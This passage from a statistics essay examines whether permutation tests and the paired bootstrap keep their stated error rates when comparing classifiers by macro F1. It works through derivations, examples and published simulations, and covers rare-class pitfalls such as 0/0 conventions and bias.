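If the items are independent and the systems are interchangeable (the null hypothesis), the observed test set was as likely to occur as any other version that swaps can produce. The test rejects only if the observed gap is among the largest 5% across all these versions, so it rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. Ritzwoller and colleagues credit the general proof to Wassily Hoeffding's 1952 work. It holds for test sets of any size and for any score, and ties between gaps only make false rejections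 less likely.

For accuracy, the same guarantee also holds under the weaker null hypothesis of equal accuracy. Each item contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the accuracy difference, and if the two accuracies are equal, −1 and 1 are equally probable. The contributions are then symmetric around zero, which is the only condition required for randomly flipping their signs.

For other averages, the test is no longer exact, but it keeps its error rate in large samples. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that when a test randomly flips the signs of paired differences, the variance of the shuffled average reflects the mean square of the differences. If their true mean is zero, the mean square is the variance, so the shuffled average has the right spread even when the differences are lopsided. With two independent samples, the test can fail when unequal group sizes combine with unequal spreads. That failure cannot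 occur in a paired design, because the two groups are always the same size.

F1 is not an average, however, and its denominators bring the trouble back.

### Equal F1 in one class

The following derivation, worked out here rather than taken from the literature, shows how far the error rate can drift. It concerns one class and a large test set. Both systems have the same population F1, called F. Let mA be the rate at which A predicts the class plus the rate at which the class occurs, and let mB be the same for B. For each item and each system, define

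w = 2·correct − F·(predicted + true)

where the three quantities are 1 or 0 as in the delta-method approximation. That approximation says that a system's test-set F1 differs from F by about the mean of w divided by m. The real difference between the systems is therefore approximately

mean over items of (wA/mA − wB/mB)

The mean square of w is c·m, where c = F(1−F)(2−F). If q is the mean of the product wA·wB, which captures the correlation between the systems, then n times the variance of the real difference is

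[c(mA + mB) − 2q] / (mA·mB)

Now shuffle. Each mixed system takes about half its labels from A and half from B, so both have the same m, the average m̄ = (mA + mB)/2. Their F1 is still F, because A and B both have an F1 of F. The shuffled difference is approximately the mean over items of ±(wA − wB)/m̄, with a random sign for each item, and n times its variance is

[c(mA + mB) − 2q] / m̄²

The top lines are the same, so q cancels, and

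true variance / permutation variance = ((mA + mB)/2)² / (mA·mB)

This ratio is the squared arithmetic mean of mA and mB divided by their squared geometric mean, so it is never below 1. It equals 1 only if both systems predict the class equally often. Otherwise the variation across shuffles is smaller than the real variation, and the test rejects too often.

The missing variation comes from items that both systems label the same way. In the real comparison, these items' contributions to the two F1 scores do not cancel, because the scores have different denominators. After shuffling, the two mixed systems have almost the same denominator, so the contributions cancel.

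Suppose a class makes up 10% of items. System A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45 on it, and system B has a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.9, so both have an F1 of 0.6. A predicts the class for 5% of items and B for 20%. Adding the class's 10% share to each gives an mA of 0.15 and an mB of 0.30. The ratio is then 0.225²/0.045, or 1.125, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 6.5% of the time.

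The ratio also has a maximum of 1/(F(2−F)). For a given F, m is smallest when precision is perfect and largest when recall is perfect, so mB/mA is at most (2−F)/F. Putting this value into the formula gives the maximum ratio.

| Shared F1 | Largest variance ratio | Actual rejection rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 5.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.19 | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 11.7% |
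| 0.3 | 1.96 | 16.2% |

So the problem is trivial for classes that both systems handle well, but can be serious for those they handle badly, which are often the rare ones. Even then, it is serious only when the systems differ greatly in how often they predict the class. If mB is one and a half times mA, the ratio is only 1.04. In class 3, P+T is 20 for A and 22 for B, and the ratio is 1.002.

An inflated error rate also leads to claims that the worse system is better. If a test rejects 16% of the time when two F1 scores are equal, it will reject nearly as often when B is very slightly worse than A, and almost half of those rejections will favour B. Researchers who reject a null hypothesis nearly always say which system is better, and Ritzwoller and colleagues note that one can regard getting the direction wrong as more serious than an ordinary type I error.

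The formula also shows that, in large samples, the test doesn't need the two systems to be interchangeable. It is enough that they have the same population confusion matrix, since mA then equals mB. For example, with three classes, A might predict 1, 2 and 3 equally often on a set of items, while B predicts 2 whenever A predicts 1, 3 whenever A predicts 2, and 1 whenever A predicts 3. The confusion matrices are identical, but the systems are not interchangeable, because A never predicts 2 when B predicts 1. *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data* (2024) proves more generally that when each unit has two measurements with the same distribution, a permutation test has the right error rate in large samples without any correction. With three or more measurements, this can fail.

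### Why macro F1 has no such bound

The one-class result depends on both systems having the same F. Equal macro F1 does not guarantee that, because a higher score on one class can offset a lower score on another. The mixed systems then have class scores between those of the originals, the numerators of the two variances no longer match, and the ratio can be above or below 1.

The true variance can also be smaller than the permutation variance. Suppose two classes are equally rare and nearly all items belong to a third. System D labels the second class perfectly, but finds only 20% of the first and assigns the rest of it to the common class. System E does the same with the two rare classes swapped, so their macro F1 is equal by symmetry. The same kind of calculation puts the true variance at about 63% of the permutation variance, so a 5% test rejects only about 1.4% of the time. This happens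 because E misses most of the second class in every test set, so D's lead there hardly varies, but the shuffles credit each item in that lead to D or E with equal probability.

A test that rejects too rarely makes few false claims, but it also misses real differences. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example when D and E have similar scores in each class but one of them predicts the rare classes much more often. The ceiling of 1/(F(2−F)) doesn't apply to macro-F1, since it came from the shared F. A researcher can't tell from two equal macro-F1 scores which way the test is off, and has to look at the confusion matrices.

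### Studentised and prepivoted tests

The usual remedy is to divide the difference by an estimate of its standard error, recomputed on every shuffle. If the real difference varies more than the shuffled ones, its standard error is also larger, so the division makes the two distributions match again. In *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, Chung and Romano prove that for two independent samples this restores the stated error rate in large samples for a wide class of parameters. The test also remains exact when both samples come from the same distribution.

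*Prepivoted Permutation Tests* (Fogarty, 2021) generalises studentising. On each shuffle, the researcher computes an ordinary large-sample p-value and uses one minus that value as the statistic. If the p-value comes from a normal approximation, this is equivalent to studentising wherever studentising works, and it also covers some statistics where studentising fails. If the p-value comes from a bootstrap, the error rate can converge to its target faster, but 1,000 resamples inside each of 10,000 shuffles require ten million recalculations. For macro F1, the natural choice is the p-value from the paired large-sample test in Takahashi et al. (2023).

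Both sets of theorems concern independent samples, but two classifiers share their test items. For a plain average of paired differences, studentising doesn't change the p-value. Swapping the two classifiers' results on an item changes only the sign of the difference, not its square, so the studentised and ordinary statistics rank the swaps in the same order. *Bootstrapping and permuting paired t-test type statistics* (2014) shows that, with a studentised average, even shuffles that ignore the pairing are valid in large samples.

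The closest published work on a problem like F1's is Konietschke and Pauly (2012), *A studentized permutation test for the nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in paired data*. Their statistic compares ranks across all the measurements, and like F1 it isn't an average of paired differences. They show that swapping within pairs fails for the raw statistic when the two measurements have different spreads, even if there is no effect. Dividing the statistic by its standard error fixes this in large samples, and the test stays exact when the pairs are exchangeable.

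The same reasoning applies to macro F1. On the real data, the difference divided by its delta-method standard error is approximately standard normal if the population scores are equal. On shuffled data, the two mixed systems have nearly the same denominators and class scores, so the delta-method formula gives the mean square of the per-item swap effects, which is the permutation variance. The shuffled ratio is therefore also approximately standard normal. Studentising works for one class or several, and it corrects tests that reject too rarely or too often. The standard error must include the covariance between the systems. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* gives a reason to studentise even if only the strict null matters, because doing so limits the chance of a wrong-direction claim to half the test's level, or 2.5% for a 5% test.

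All of this holds in large samples, and how large they must be depends on how good the standard error is. Konietschke and Pauly checked their test's error rate with only 7 and 10 pairs. With 10 pairs, their test stayed close to 5% whether or not the pairs were exchangeable, and with 7 it rejected slightly too often. Chung and Romano's simulations were less encouraging. They compared the medians of two normal distributions with different spreads, and estimated the standard error of a median with a bootstrap. The table gives the rejection rates of a 5% test when the medians were equal:

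| Sample sizes | Ordinary test | Studentised test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| 13 and 21 | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 101 and 101 | 23.1% | 6.2% |
| 401 and 401 | 22.5% | 5.3% |

Studentising made almost no difference at 13 and 21 observations. It removed most of the error only when each sample had about a hundred.

For macro F1, the problem is again the rare class, which adds nothing to the estimated variance when a system has no correct predictions in it. Shuffling can create such a system even when both original systems have correct predictions in that class, if the coin flips assign them all to the other system. Konietschke and Pauly recommend replacing a standard error of zero with 1/n, but that rule does not help here because the common classes keep the total estimated variance above zero.

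Studentising the difference between A and B leaves the p-value at 0.5, because half of the 32 sets of swaps give a difference at least as large as the observed 1.03 standard errors. The 16 sets that keep the two class-3 items together give absolute values from 1.03 to 1.85, and the other 16 give values below 0.4. Those two items supply most of the difference and 78% of its estimated variance, so dividing the difference by its standard error adds almost no new information.

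### Is interchangeability the right null hypothesis?

Zmigrod and colleagues argue that the permutation test already tests the hypothesis we should care about, which is that the outputs are independent of which system produced them. If learning that an output came from A rather than B tells us nothing about it, we have no reason to prefer either system. On this view the test needs no repair, because it is exact for the right null hypothesis and its behaviour under equal F1 is irrelevant.

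If the systems are interchangeable, there is no reason to prefer one, but it doesn't follow that there is a reason whenever they are not. Systems A and C from the first section are not interchangeable, and someone who cares mostly about class 3 should prefer C, but neither is better on macro F1.

Statisticians have disagreed since the 1930s about which null hypothesis to test. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (Fogarty, 2016) describes the dispute between Ronald Fisher, who tested whether a treatment had no effect on anyone, and Jerzy Neyman, who tested whether its average effect was zero. For classifiers, Fisher's null corresponds to the two systems being interchangeable, and Neyman's to their having equal macro F1. Defenders of Fisher's null, such as Paul Rosenbaum, accept that rejecting it does not show a predictably positive or negative effect,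 but they value the rejection because it shows there is something to explain. This is a reasonable defence for classifiers if the next step is to compare the confusion matrices and find out where the systems differ.

Fogarty shows that in matched pairs, a permutation test with a studentised statistic is exact under Fisher's null and has the right error rate in large samples under Neyman's. I expect most researchers who compare classifiers to want Neyman's version, because they publish claims that one classifier scores higher than another.

 

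The choice matters when a rare class has a low F1 and one system predicts it several times as often as the other, which a researcher can check by comparing P+T in the two confusion matrices. Where both systems have an F1 of 0.8 or more in a class, the one-class formula puts the false positive rate of a 5% test at no more than about 5.5%, so a researcher can use the ordinary test for either null with little harm.

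## Does the paired bootstrap keep its stated error rate?

The paired bootstrap never swaps labels between systems, so it does not need the systems to be interchangeable. It imitates the collection of a new test set. For A and B it works like this:

1. Compute B's macro F1 minus A's on the 200 items.
2. Draw 200 items at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Each item brings its true class and both systems' labels with it.
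3. Compute the difference again on the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.

Each resample repeats some test items and omits about 37% of the test set. The spread of the resampled macro-F1 differences estimates how much the difference would vary between real test sets. Koehn (2004) proposed the method for machine translation, where the usual score, BLEU, also has no convenient variance formula.

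In the paired bootstrap, each system keeps its own labels and therefore its own denominators. This preserves the variation that shuffling removes. Removing that variation made the permutation test reject too often in the previous section. So the bootstrap's null hypothesis is the one most researchers have in mind. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), which bootstraps F1 differences, states this null as equality of the population-level metric. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026), a paper on finding knee abnormalities in MRI scans, uses a permutation test on a different macro-averaged score. It warns that the permutation test's null is stronger than equality of that score, and adds a second test that does not assume interchangeability.

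### Three ways to turn resamples into a decision

The most common rule uses the percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled differences. The researcher rejects the hypothesis of equal macro-F1 if the interval excludes zero.

Another rule computes a two-sided p-value by doubling the share of resamples in which the lead disappears or reverses. This p-value falls below 0.05 when the 95% percentile interval excludes zero, so the two rules are equivalent.

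In the shifted test, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, instead count the resamples whose lead is more than twice the observed one. They double the lead because the resampled differences scatter around the observed lead, not around zero. If the true difference is zero, the observed lead overestimates it by the lead's full size, and a resample overestimates the observed lead by the same amount when its own lead is twice as large.

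The shifted test therefore uses the upper tail of the resampled differences, while the percentile rule uses the lower tail. They agree if the distribution is symmetric around the observed lead. The shifted test also assumes that the distribution would have the same shape if the null were true. This holds only roughly for F1, because the variance of a class's F1 depends on the F1 itself.

The choice can matter in published results. The largest gain in *From Confusion to Clarity* is 2.7 points of macro F1, with a percentile interval from 1.0 to 5.5 and a p-value of 0.005. Twice the gain is 5.4 points, just inside the upper end of the interval, so at least 2.5% of the resamples must exceed 5.4. The shifted test would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.025, or 0.05 after doubling, which makes a clearly significant result borderline. The interval in *Baszta* is lopsided the other way, extending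 0.193 below the observed difference of −0.070 and 0.116 above it.

The reversal share is also easy to misread. In 2004, Keller and colleagues compared two text classifiers on 7,909 Reuters news stories and checked the bootstrap against 1,000 test sets of the same size, drawn from 790,900 other stories. They did this for three groups of 21 categories:

| Category group | Resamples in which the apparent winner led | New test sets in which it led |
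|---|---|---|
| X | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| Y | 54.2% | 69.1% |
| Z | 96.5% | 82.5% |

Keller and colleagues' claim that the results for X and Z are over-confident does not follow from the mismatch between the two columns, which would occur even with a perfect test. If two systems were equally good, each would lead on about half of new test sets, but the bootstrap share from a single test set could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on its items. Checking the error rate requires many test sets and a null hypothesis known to be true.

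### The bootstrap on systems A and B

B's lead over A depends on two class-3 items. The chance that a resample contains neither is (1 − 2/200)²⁰⁰, or 13.4%. In these resamples the two systems have the same class-3 F1 and disagree only on the three class-1 items that B gets wrong, so B can at best tie with A. In about another 2.6% of resamples, one of the class-3 items appears, but the class-1 items appear often enough to outweigh it. B's lead therefore disappears in about 16% of resamples.

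| Method | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, lead disappears | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Bootstrap, lead more than doubles | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Permutation test | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Normal approximation | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The bootstrap percentile interval runs from about −0.02 to about +0.11, so it includes zero, and the difference isn't significant under any method. The upper end is further from the observed 0.032 than the lower end is, because a resample can contain the two class-3 items four or five times but can't contain them fewer than zero times.

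The permutation test gives a larger p-value than the bootstrap because it can produce class-3 items that A gets right and B gets wrong. The test set has no such items, since B is right on every class-3 item where the systems disagree. The permutation test creates them by swapping the two systems' predictions, whereas the bootstrap can only repeat or omit existing items.

Suppose systems A and B disagree only on a few items of one rare class, and B gets all of them right while A puts them all in the same wrong class. The bootstrap's two-sided p-value is twice the chance that a resample contains none of these items. The permutation test's p-value is the chance that randomly swapping the two systems' predictions leaves all the correct ones with the same system. The ratio of the permutation p-value to the bootstrap p-value grows with the number of these items.

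| Items, all favouring B | Resamples containing none | Bootstrap p-value | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.4% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.035 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.013 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.005 | 0.031 |

When every disagreement favours the same system, the bootstrap needs four disagreements to report a difference and the permutation test needs six. If two interchangeable systems disagree on exactly four items, all four will favour the same system one time in eight, so the bootstrap will wrongly report a difference that often. With three or fewer disagreements, it never reports one. If the number of disagreements varies across test sets around an average of four or five, these effects roughly cancel and the error rate is between 4% and 5%. With an average of two, it is about 1.4%. So for interchangeable systems that seldom disagree, the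 bootstrap is conservative on average, even though its individual p-values look too small.

### Equal macro F1 with different errors

The bootstrap can do much worse when the systems have equal macro F1 but make different kinds of errors. Suppose a system G behaves like B, except that it assigns class 2 to 11 of the class-1 items that A gets right, whereas B does so for three. With these counts as population rates, G's class F1 scores are 0.885, 0.659 and 0.727, and its macro F1 is 0.757, the same as A's. G's gain on a few class-3 items offsets its loss on many class-1 items.

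If we draw test sets of 200 items from this population, 13.4% of them will contain none of the class-3 items that G gets right and A gets wrong. On such a test set, every disagreement favours A, so A scores higher on the test set and in every resample, except for a tie when a resample misses all of the roughly 11 class-1 items. The percentile interval therefore almost always excludes zero, and the researcher concludes that A is better. This alone gives a test with a nominal 5% level an error rate of about 13%, and nearly all of the errors favour A.

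The permutation test would reject on the same test sets, since 11 disagreements in one direction give a p-value of 0.001. Resampling targets the right null hypothesis, but it relies on the test set being representative of the population. Any rare kind of item missing from the test set is also missing from every resample.

### The simulation by Keller, Bengio and Wong

The most direct evidence on the bootstrap's error rate for F1 comes from Keller, Bengio and Wong's *Benchmarking Non-Parametric Statistical Tests* (2005). They took 806,791 Reuters stories labelled with 101 categories, trained classifiers on 7,982 of them, and treated the other 798,809 as the whole population, so they could compute each classifier's population F1 directly.

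They treated each category as a separate yes-or-no task and compared three models: a linear support vector machine (SVM), an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and a small neural network. The two SVMs usually gave very similar results, while the network was worse on average. For each category and test-set size, from 100 to 6,000 stories, they drew 500 test sets and ran the tests on each. The F1 bootstrap used 5,000 resamples and the percentile rule. For comparison, they also bootstrapped the difference in error rates and ran McNemar's test and the proportion test.

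Most categories were rare, with 10 to 100 stories outside the category for each one inside it. Keller and colleagues also merged categories at random to make more balanced tasks.

When the models were dissimilar (an SVM and the network), the F1 bootstrap on average rejected a true null more often than its stated 5%, though the excess shrank as test sets grew. The error rate varied a lot between categories, and 5% was within one standard deviation of the average for most plotted test set sizes. When the models were the two SVMs, the bootstrap rejected a true null too rarely, even on quite small test sets.

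The test may be cautious with similar models because the two SVMs seldom disagreed, and a bootstrap with only a few disagreements can't reach significance. The excess errors with dissimilar models may have the same cause as in the example of A and G. Two models can reach equal F1 by finding different numbers of the rare stories and making different numbers of false alarms, and a small test set may fail to show one of those differences. Keller and colleagues do not test either explanation.

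Among the error-based tests, McNemar's test and the bootstrap on error rates were always cautious, but had little power when the models were similar, even on large test sets. The proportion test was usually more cautious still, but it rejected too often when similar models were compared on small, unbalanced test sets. The F1 bootstrap had the most power. Some of that advantage probably comes from its higher error rate, since a test that rejects too often also detects more real differences. The tests also have different null hypotheses.

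Keller and colleagues are less clear about how they identified a true null. They define it as a difference of zero in F1 over the whole population, but two different models will rarely tie exactly on 798,809 stories. The number of categories counted as having a real difference also changes with the size of the test set, which could not happen if only exact ties counted as nulls. They probably treated differences below some threshold that depends on test set size as zero, and they refer readers to a technical report for details. Some of the errors they counted may therefore be correct detections of small differences, which would make the bootstrap look somewhat worse than it is.

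Some points in their graphs also rest on very little data. For the two SVMs, the power estimates at sizes from 100 to 1,000 come from a single category, and Keller and colleagues call them unreliable. For dissimilar models on unbalanced tasks, at some sizes no category had a true null, so they could not estimate the error rate.

All of these results are for the F1 of one class. The unbalanced tasks are the closest match to macro-F1 with a rare class, but they can't show what happens when a gain in one class offsets a loss in another, as with A and G.

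### Why search-engine studies found little difference

Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007) compared the same tests on search engines and found that the choice hardly matters. In *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, they ran a permutation test, a shifted bootstrap and a paired t-test on 18,820 pairs of systems submitted to TREC, a series of search evaluations. Each system's overall score was the mean of its scores, from 0 to 1, on 50 queries. After they removed the pairs that every test found overwhelmingly different, the p-values from these three tests typically differed by about 0.01. In one example they were 0.0138, 0.0107 and 0.0153.

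But tests that agree can all be wrong, so this comparison doesn't establish their error rates. Urbano, De Lima and Hanjalic (2019) measured them in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*. They fitted statistical models to real TREC scores, gave both systems in each pair the same distribution of scores, and simulated new queries. With 50 queries, at the 5% level, the t-test and the permutation test rejected 5% of the time and the bootstrap rejected 5.9%. At the 1% level, the bootstrap rejected 1.4%. The bootstrap also had slightly more power than the other tests, especially with few queries, but Urbano and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using it.

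The bootstrap exceeds its stated error rate by almost exactly as much as theory predicts for an average of 50 values. Its variance divides by 50 where the unbiased estimate divides by 49, and its tails are close to normal, while the t-test uses wider ones to allow for uncertainty in the variance. If the values are roughly normal, these two effects give error rates of 5.8% at the 5% level and 1.4% at the 1% level. The excess shrinks as the number of values grows, but for an average of ten values the error rate at the 5% level is nearly 10%.

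The tests' agreement when the metric is an average may not carry over to macro F1, for three reasons. First, each query has its own score and both systems have the same number of queries, so swapping and resampling approximate the same distribution, but the denominators in macro F1 depend on the system, and the two procedures treat them differently. Second, all fifty queries contribute to the result, whereas two of the 200 items largely decide the comparison of A and B. Third, Urbano and colleagues gave both systems the same distribution of scores, so the null hypothesis they tested was close to interchangeability, under which the permutation test should do well anyway.

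The same limits apply to studies of accuracy, another average. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated right-or-wrong answers from pairs of systems and found that the bootstrap and McNemar's test had a median power of 0.79, where theory predicted 0.80. Evidence from machine translation is more relevant because BLEU, like macro-F1, pools counts over the whole test set before dividing. In *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, Riezler and Maxwell (2005) found that a permutation test gave more conservative p-values than the bootstrap, and concluded that the bootstrap was more likely to produce type I errors. A and B show the same pattern, with a p-value of 0.32 from the bootstrap and 0.50 from the permutation test, but the smaller p-value shows an inflated error rate only if the larger one is correct.

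### Software that resamples part of the test set

Software can change the test without the researcher noticing. *Hard and Soft Evaluation of NLP models with BOOtSTrap SAmpling* (Fornaciari, Poesio and colleagues, 2022) presents BooStSa, a package that tests differences in macro F1 by counting the resamples in which the lead is more than twice the observed one. But its resamples are smaller than the test set. They can be only 5% to 50% of its size, and the default is 10%.

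Fornaciari and colleagues chose these limits because they worried that large resamples would resemble the test set too closely. But smaller samples give noisier scores. Differences on 10% of the items have a standard deviation about 3.2 times that of differences on the full test set, and the package compares them with the observed lead without correction. A lead therefore has to be more than five standard errors, instead of 1.6, to reach the 5% level. For A and B, a default resample has 20 items, and 82% of the resamples contain neither of the decisive class-3 items.

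Fornaciari and colleagues give an example in which two systems label the parts of speech in a test set of 3,064 items. The gain of 0.57 F1 points is significant only when the resamples contain more than 30% of the test set. So a researcher who uses the default resample size will miss many real differences, and one who tries several sizes can pick one that gives the result they want.

The package errs in the opposite direction when a researcher trains each system several times. It joins the predictions from all the runs and treats them as one test set. Five runs on 200 items give 1,000 rows but only 200 independent items, so the resampled differences vary too little and the p-values are too small.

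The size of the test set and the similarity of the systems matter with full-size resamples too. According to notes by a reading group at ÚFAL (2013), a language-technology institute in Prague, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found across many pairs of systems that similar systems reach significance with smaller gains, and that the gain needed falls as the test set grows. A fixed rule such as "one point is significant" therefore cannot replace the test.

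### No published error rate for macro F1

There appears to be no published simulation of how often the paired bootstrap rejects the hypothesis of equal macro F1 when it is true. Among the nearest studies, Hsu and colleagues did not include a bootstrap and left macro F1 to future work, and Takahashi and colleagues measured only the coverage of their interval for a single system. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) also compares intervals, including two kinds of bootstrap interval, by their coverage.

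A researcher can run the missing simulation for a particular test set by building a joint table of true classes and both systems' labels, adjusted until the two population macro F1 scores are equal. The researcher then draws many test sets from the table, bootstraps each one and counts the rejections. With 2,000 test sets and 1,000 resamples of each, this takes two million calculations of the difference and estimates a 5% error rate to within about half a point (one standard error). The result depends on the table, because many different tables give equal macro F1. Interchangeable systems that rarely disagree would show an error rate below the stated one, while a pair like A and G would show a rate of 13% or more.

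## What goes wrong when a class has only a few test examples?

The rarest class in the worked example has ten test items, and the rarest class in many real test sets has fewer. One of the 12 classification test sets in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* has 823 images of the digestive tract, with only two in its smallest class. Classes this small cause problems for macro F1 itself and for both tests.

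### A floor under the permutation p-value

In a permutation test with d discordant items, there are 2ᵈ possible sets of swaps. Swapping none of the items gives the observed gap, and swapping all of them reverses its sign but not its size. At least two sets therefore count towards the two-sided p-value, which cannot fall below 2/2ᵈ. For A and B this minimum is 0.0625, so their comparison could not have reached the 5% level whatever the outcome, and extra shuffles would not have helped.

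Even the minimum of six discordant items may not be enough if most of the macro-F1 gap comes from a rare class. Disagreements on items from common classes increase the number of possible combinations of swaps but barely change macro-F1, so the p-value stays near 2/2ʳ, where r is the number of disagreements involving the rare class. A class with five test items can have at most five such disagreements, plus any items from other classes that only one system wrongly assigns to it. The permutation test can therefore rarely detect a difference confined to such a class, however large.

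Because the p-value can take only certain values, the test's real error rate is usually well below 5%. If every disagreement changes the score by the same amount, the test wrongly reports a difference between interchangeable systems 3.1% of the time with six disagreements, 0.8% with eight and 3.9% with nine.

### Resamples that lose a class

The bootstrap can drop a class entirely, whereas shuffling labels keeps every test item. With 200 test items, a one-item class is missing from 36.7% of resamples, a three-item class from 4.9%, and a ten-item class from 0.004%, by the same calculation as for B's two decisive class-3 items.

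When a class is missing, its F1, 2TP/(P+T), is zero if the system assigns any item to that class, because P is then above zero. If the system assigns none, F1 is 0/0, and the researcher or the software has to choose a value.

Suppose class 3 had only three items. A system H scores 0.92 on class 1 and 0.75 on class 2, as A does, and it finds all three class-3 items without putting anything else there. Its class-3 F1 is 1 and its macro F1 is 0.890. In the 4.9% of resamples without class 3, the result depends on the convention:

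| Value given to 0/0 | Macro F1 in those resamples | Approximate 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Class dropped from the average | 0.84 | 0.83 to 0.93 |

The interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, and 4.9% of resamples lack the class, so the lower end depends on how 0/0 is scored. Scoring it as zero gives a wide interval for a bad reason, because a resample with no class-3 items counts as a total failure on class 3. The other two conventions treat H's perfect score on three items as almost certain.

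Researchers may not know which convention they are using. The documentation of *f1_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, says that an undefined F1 is set to 0 by default, with a warning. The *zero_division* setting can change this to 1 or exclude the class from the average. But unless the researcher supplies a list of classes, the function averages only over labels that appear in the true classes or the predictions, so by default macro F1 in effect drops a class missing from both. An older version of the documentation describes the rule in terms of undefined precision or recall instead. Precision is undefined whenever a system never predicts a class, even if the class occurs, so that wording left it less clear which classes the averaging would skip.

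In a paired comparison, dropping a class can mean that the two systems' scores are averaged over different numbers of classes. Suppose a second system makes the same predictions as H, except that it also puts one class-1 item in class 3. H's lead on the test set is about 0.05. About 3.1% of resamples contain that item but no class-3 items, and in those resamples the second system's class-3 F1 is 0 while H's is 0/0. The upper end of the interval for H's lead is about 0.17 if 0/0 counts as 0, 0.27 if the class is dropped, and 0.33 if 0/0 counts as 1. A researcher can avoid this mismatch by passing the full list of classes to the scoring function and stating how 0/0 is counted.

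The other formula for macro F1, the F1 of averages, is undefined more often. Takahashi and colleagues point out that this happens whenever some class has no true items or no predicted ones. In their scenario with 25 items and classes of 80%, 10% and 10%, it happens in about one test set in six. The mean of class F1 scores is undefined only if a class has neither true nor predicted items, which happens in about one test set in 180.

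### Classes with a score of exactly 0 or 1

If a system finds none of a class's test items, it also finds none in any resample. If it finds them all without false alarms, its F1 for the class is 1 in every resample that contains the class. In both cases the bootstrap estimates no uncertainty in the class score, just as the delta method does.

Lam and colleagues compare intervals for the F1 of one class that avoid this. One is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities in place of a normal approximation. Applied to a system with no false alarms, it gives these limits at the 95% level:

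| Items in the class | Lowest plausible F1 if the system finds all | Highest plausible F1 if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

H's perfect score on three items is therefore compatible with a population F1 of 0.45. If the other two class scores stay the same, H's macro F1 could be as low as 0.71, well below two of the three intervals above.

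### The downward bias of F1

F1 scores from small test sets are also too low on average. Let J be the share of correct predictions among the items that belong to a class or that the system assigns to it. Lam and colleagues write F1 as 2J/(1+J), which flattens as J rises, so a drop in J lowers F1 by more than an equal increase raises it. Suppose J is 0.5 in the population, so that F1 is 0.667, and that half of all test sets give a J of 0.3 and half give 0.7. The F1 scores are then 0.462 and 0.824, which average 0.643.

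The size of the bias follows from a standard second-order approximation, half the curvature of the function times the variance of J. For F1 this simplifies to

bias ≈ −F(1−F) / (P+T)

This bias equals the delta-method variance divided by −(2−F), so it shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the class, while the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the size. For A's class 3, the bias is −0.012 and the standard error is 0.130. Over the three classes, A's macro F1 is about half a point too low on average. Resampling repeats the effect, since A's class-3 score averages about 0.59 in the resamples, compared with 0.60 on the test set.

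Most of the bias cancels when two systems are compared. B's macro F1 is too low by about 0.004 and A's by 0.005, so the bias favors B by 0.001, far below the 0.031 standard error of the difference. The bias matters more if one system predicts the class more often than the other. The two systems in the derivation for the permutation test both have an F1 of 0.6 on a class with 10% of the items, but one predicts the class four times as often. On a 50-item test set, the approximation puts the bias at −0.016 for that system and −0.032 for the other. The difference gives the system that predicts the class more often an advantage of about 1.6 points of F1 in that class, or half a point of macro F1 with three classes.

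### How often intervals miss the true score

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (January 2026) measures coverage for 19 trained models on each of 12 image-classification tasks, which have two to six classes and test sets of 53 to 24,318 images. For each model and task, the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw outputs and treated it as the population. They drew 10,000 test sets from it at each of nine sizes from 10 to 250, and computed bootstrap intervals on each set. For macro F1 and balanced accuracy (the mean of the class recalls), they also drew 3,500 test sets at each of the sizes 500, 1,000 and 5,000.

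Coverage was lower for the macro-averaged version of a metric than for the micro-averaged version in all 36 comparisons (four pairs of metrics at nine sample sizes). Accuracy reached about 94% coverage with 50 images, while balanced accuracy needed three times as many. The paper plots its macro-F1 results without tabulating them, but reports that coverage for macro F1 also always approached 95% more slowly than for micro F1. Macro intervals were not consistently wider than micro ones, so extra width did not make up for the slower convergence. The closest tabulated figures for macro F1 are still those of Takahashi and colleagues for the delta method.

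The researchers suggest that micro-averaging works better because it pools n items over all classes and so has more observations. That does not explain the gap for F1 when each item has one label, because micro F1 is then accuracy, an average over n items however many classes there are. A more likely cause is that some of the class scores are based on few items.

At a test-set size of 50, every case in which the percentile interval for accuracy had unusually low coverage came from an imbalanced dataset. In one set of 6,541 skin images, the rare class makes up 1.8% of the items. Six models had an accuracy of 0.98 there, the same as a model that always predicts the common class, and their intervals covered the true value only 57% to 59% of the time. This is probably because 41% of 50-image test sets contain no rare case. On those test sets, a model that never predicts the rare class scores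 100% in the original sample and in every resample, so its interval is the single point 1 and misses the true accuracy of 0.98. The share of test sets that do contain a rare case, 59%, almost exactly matches the reported coverage.

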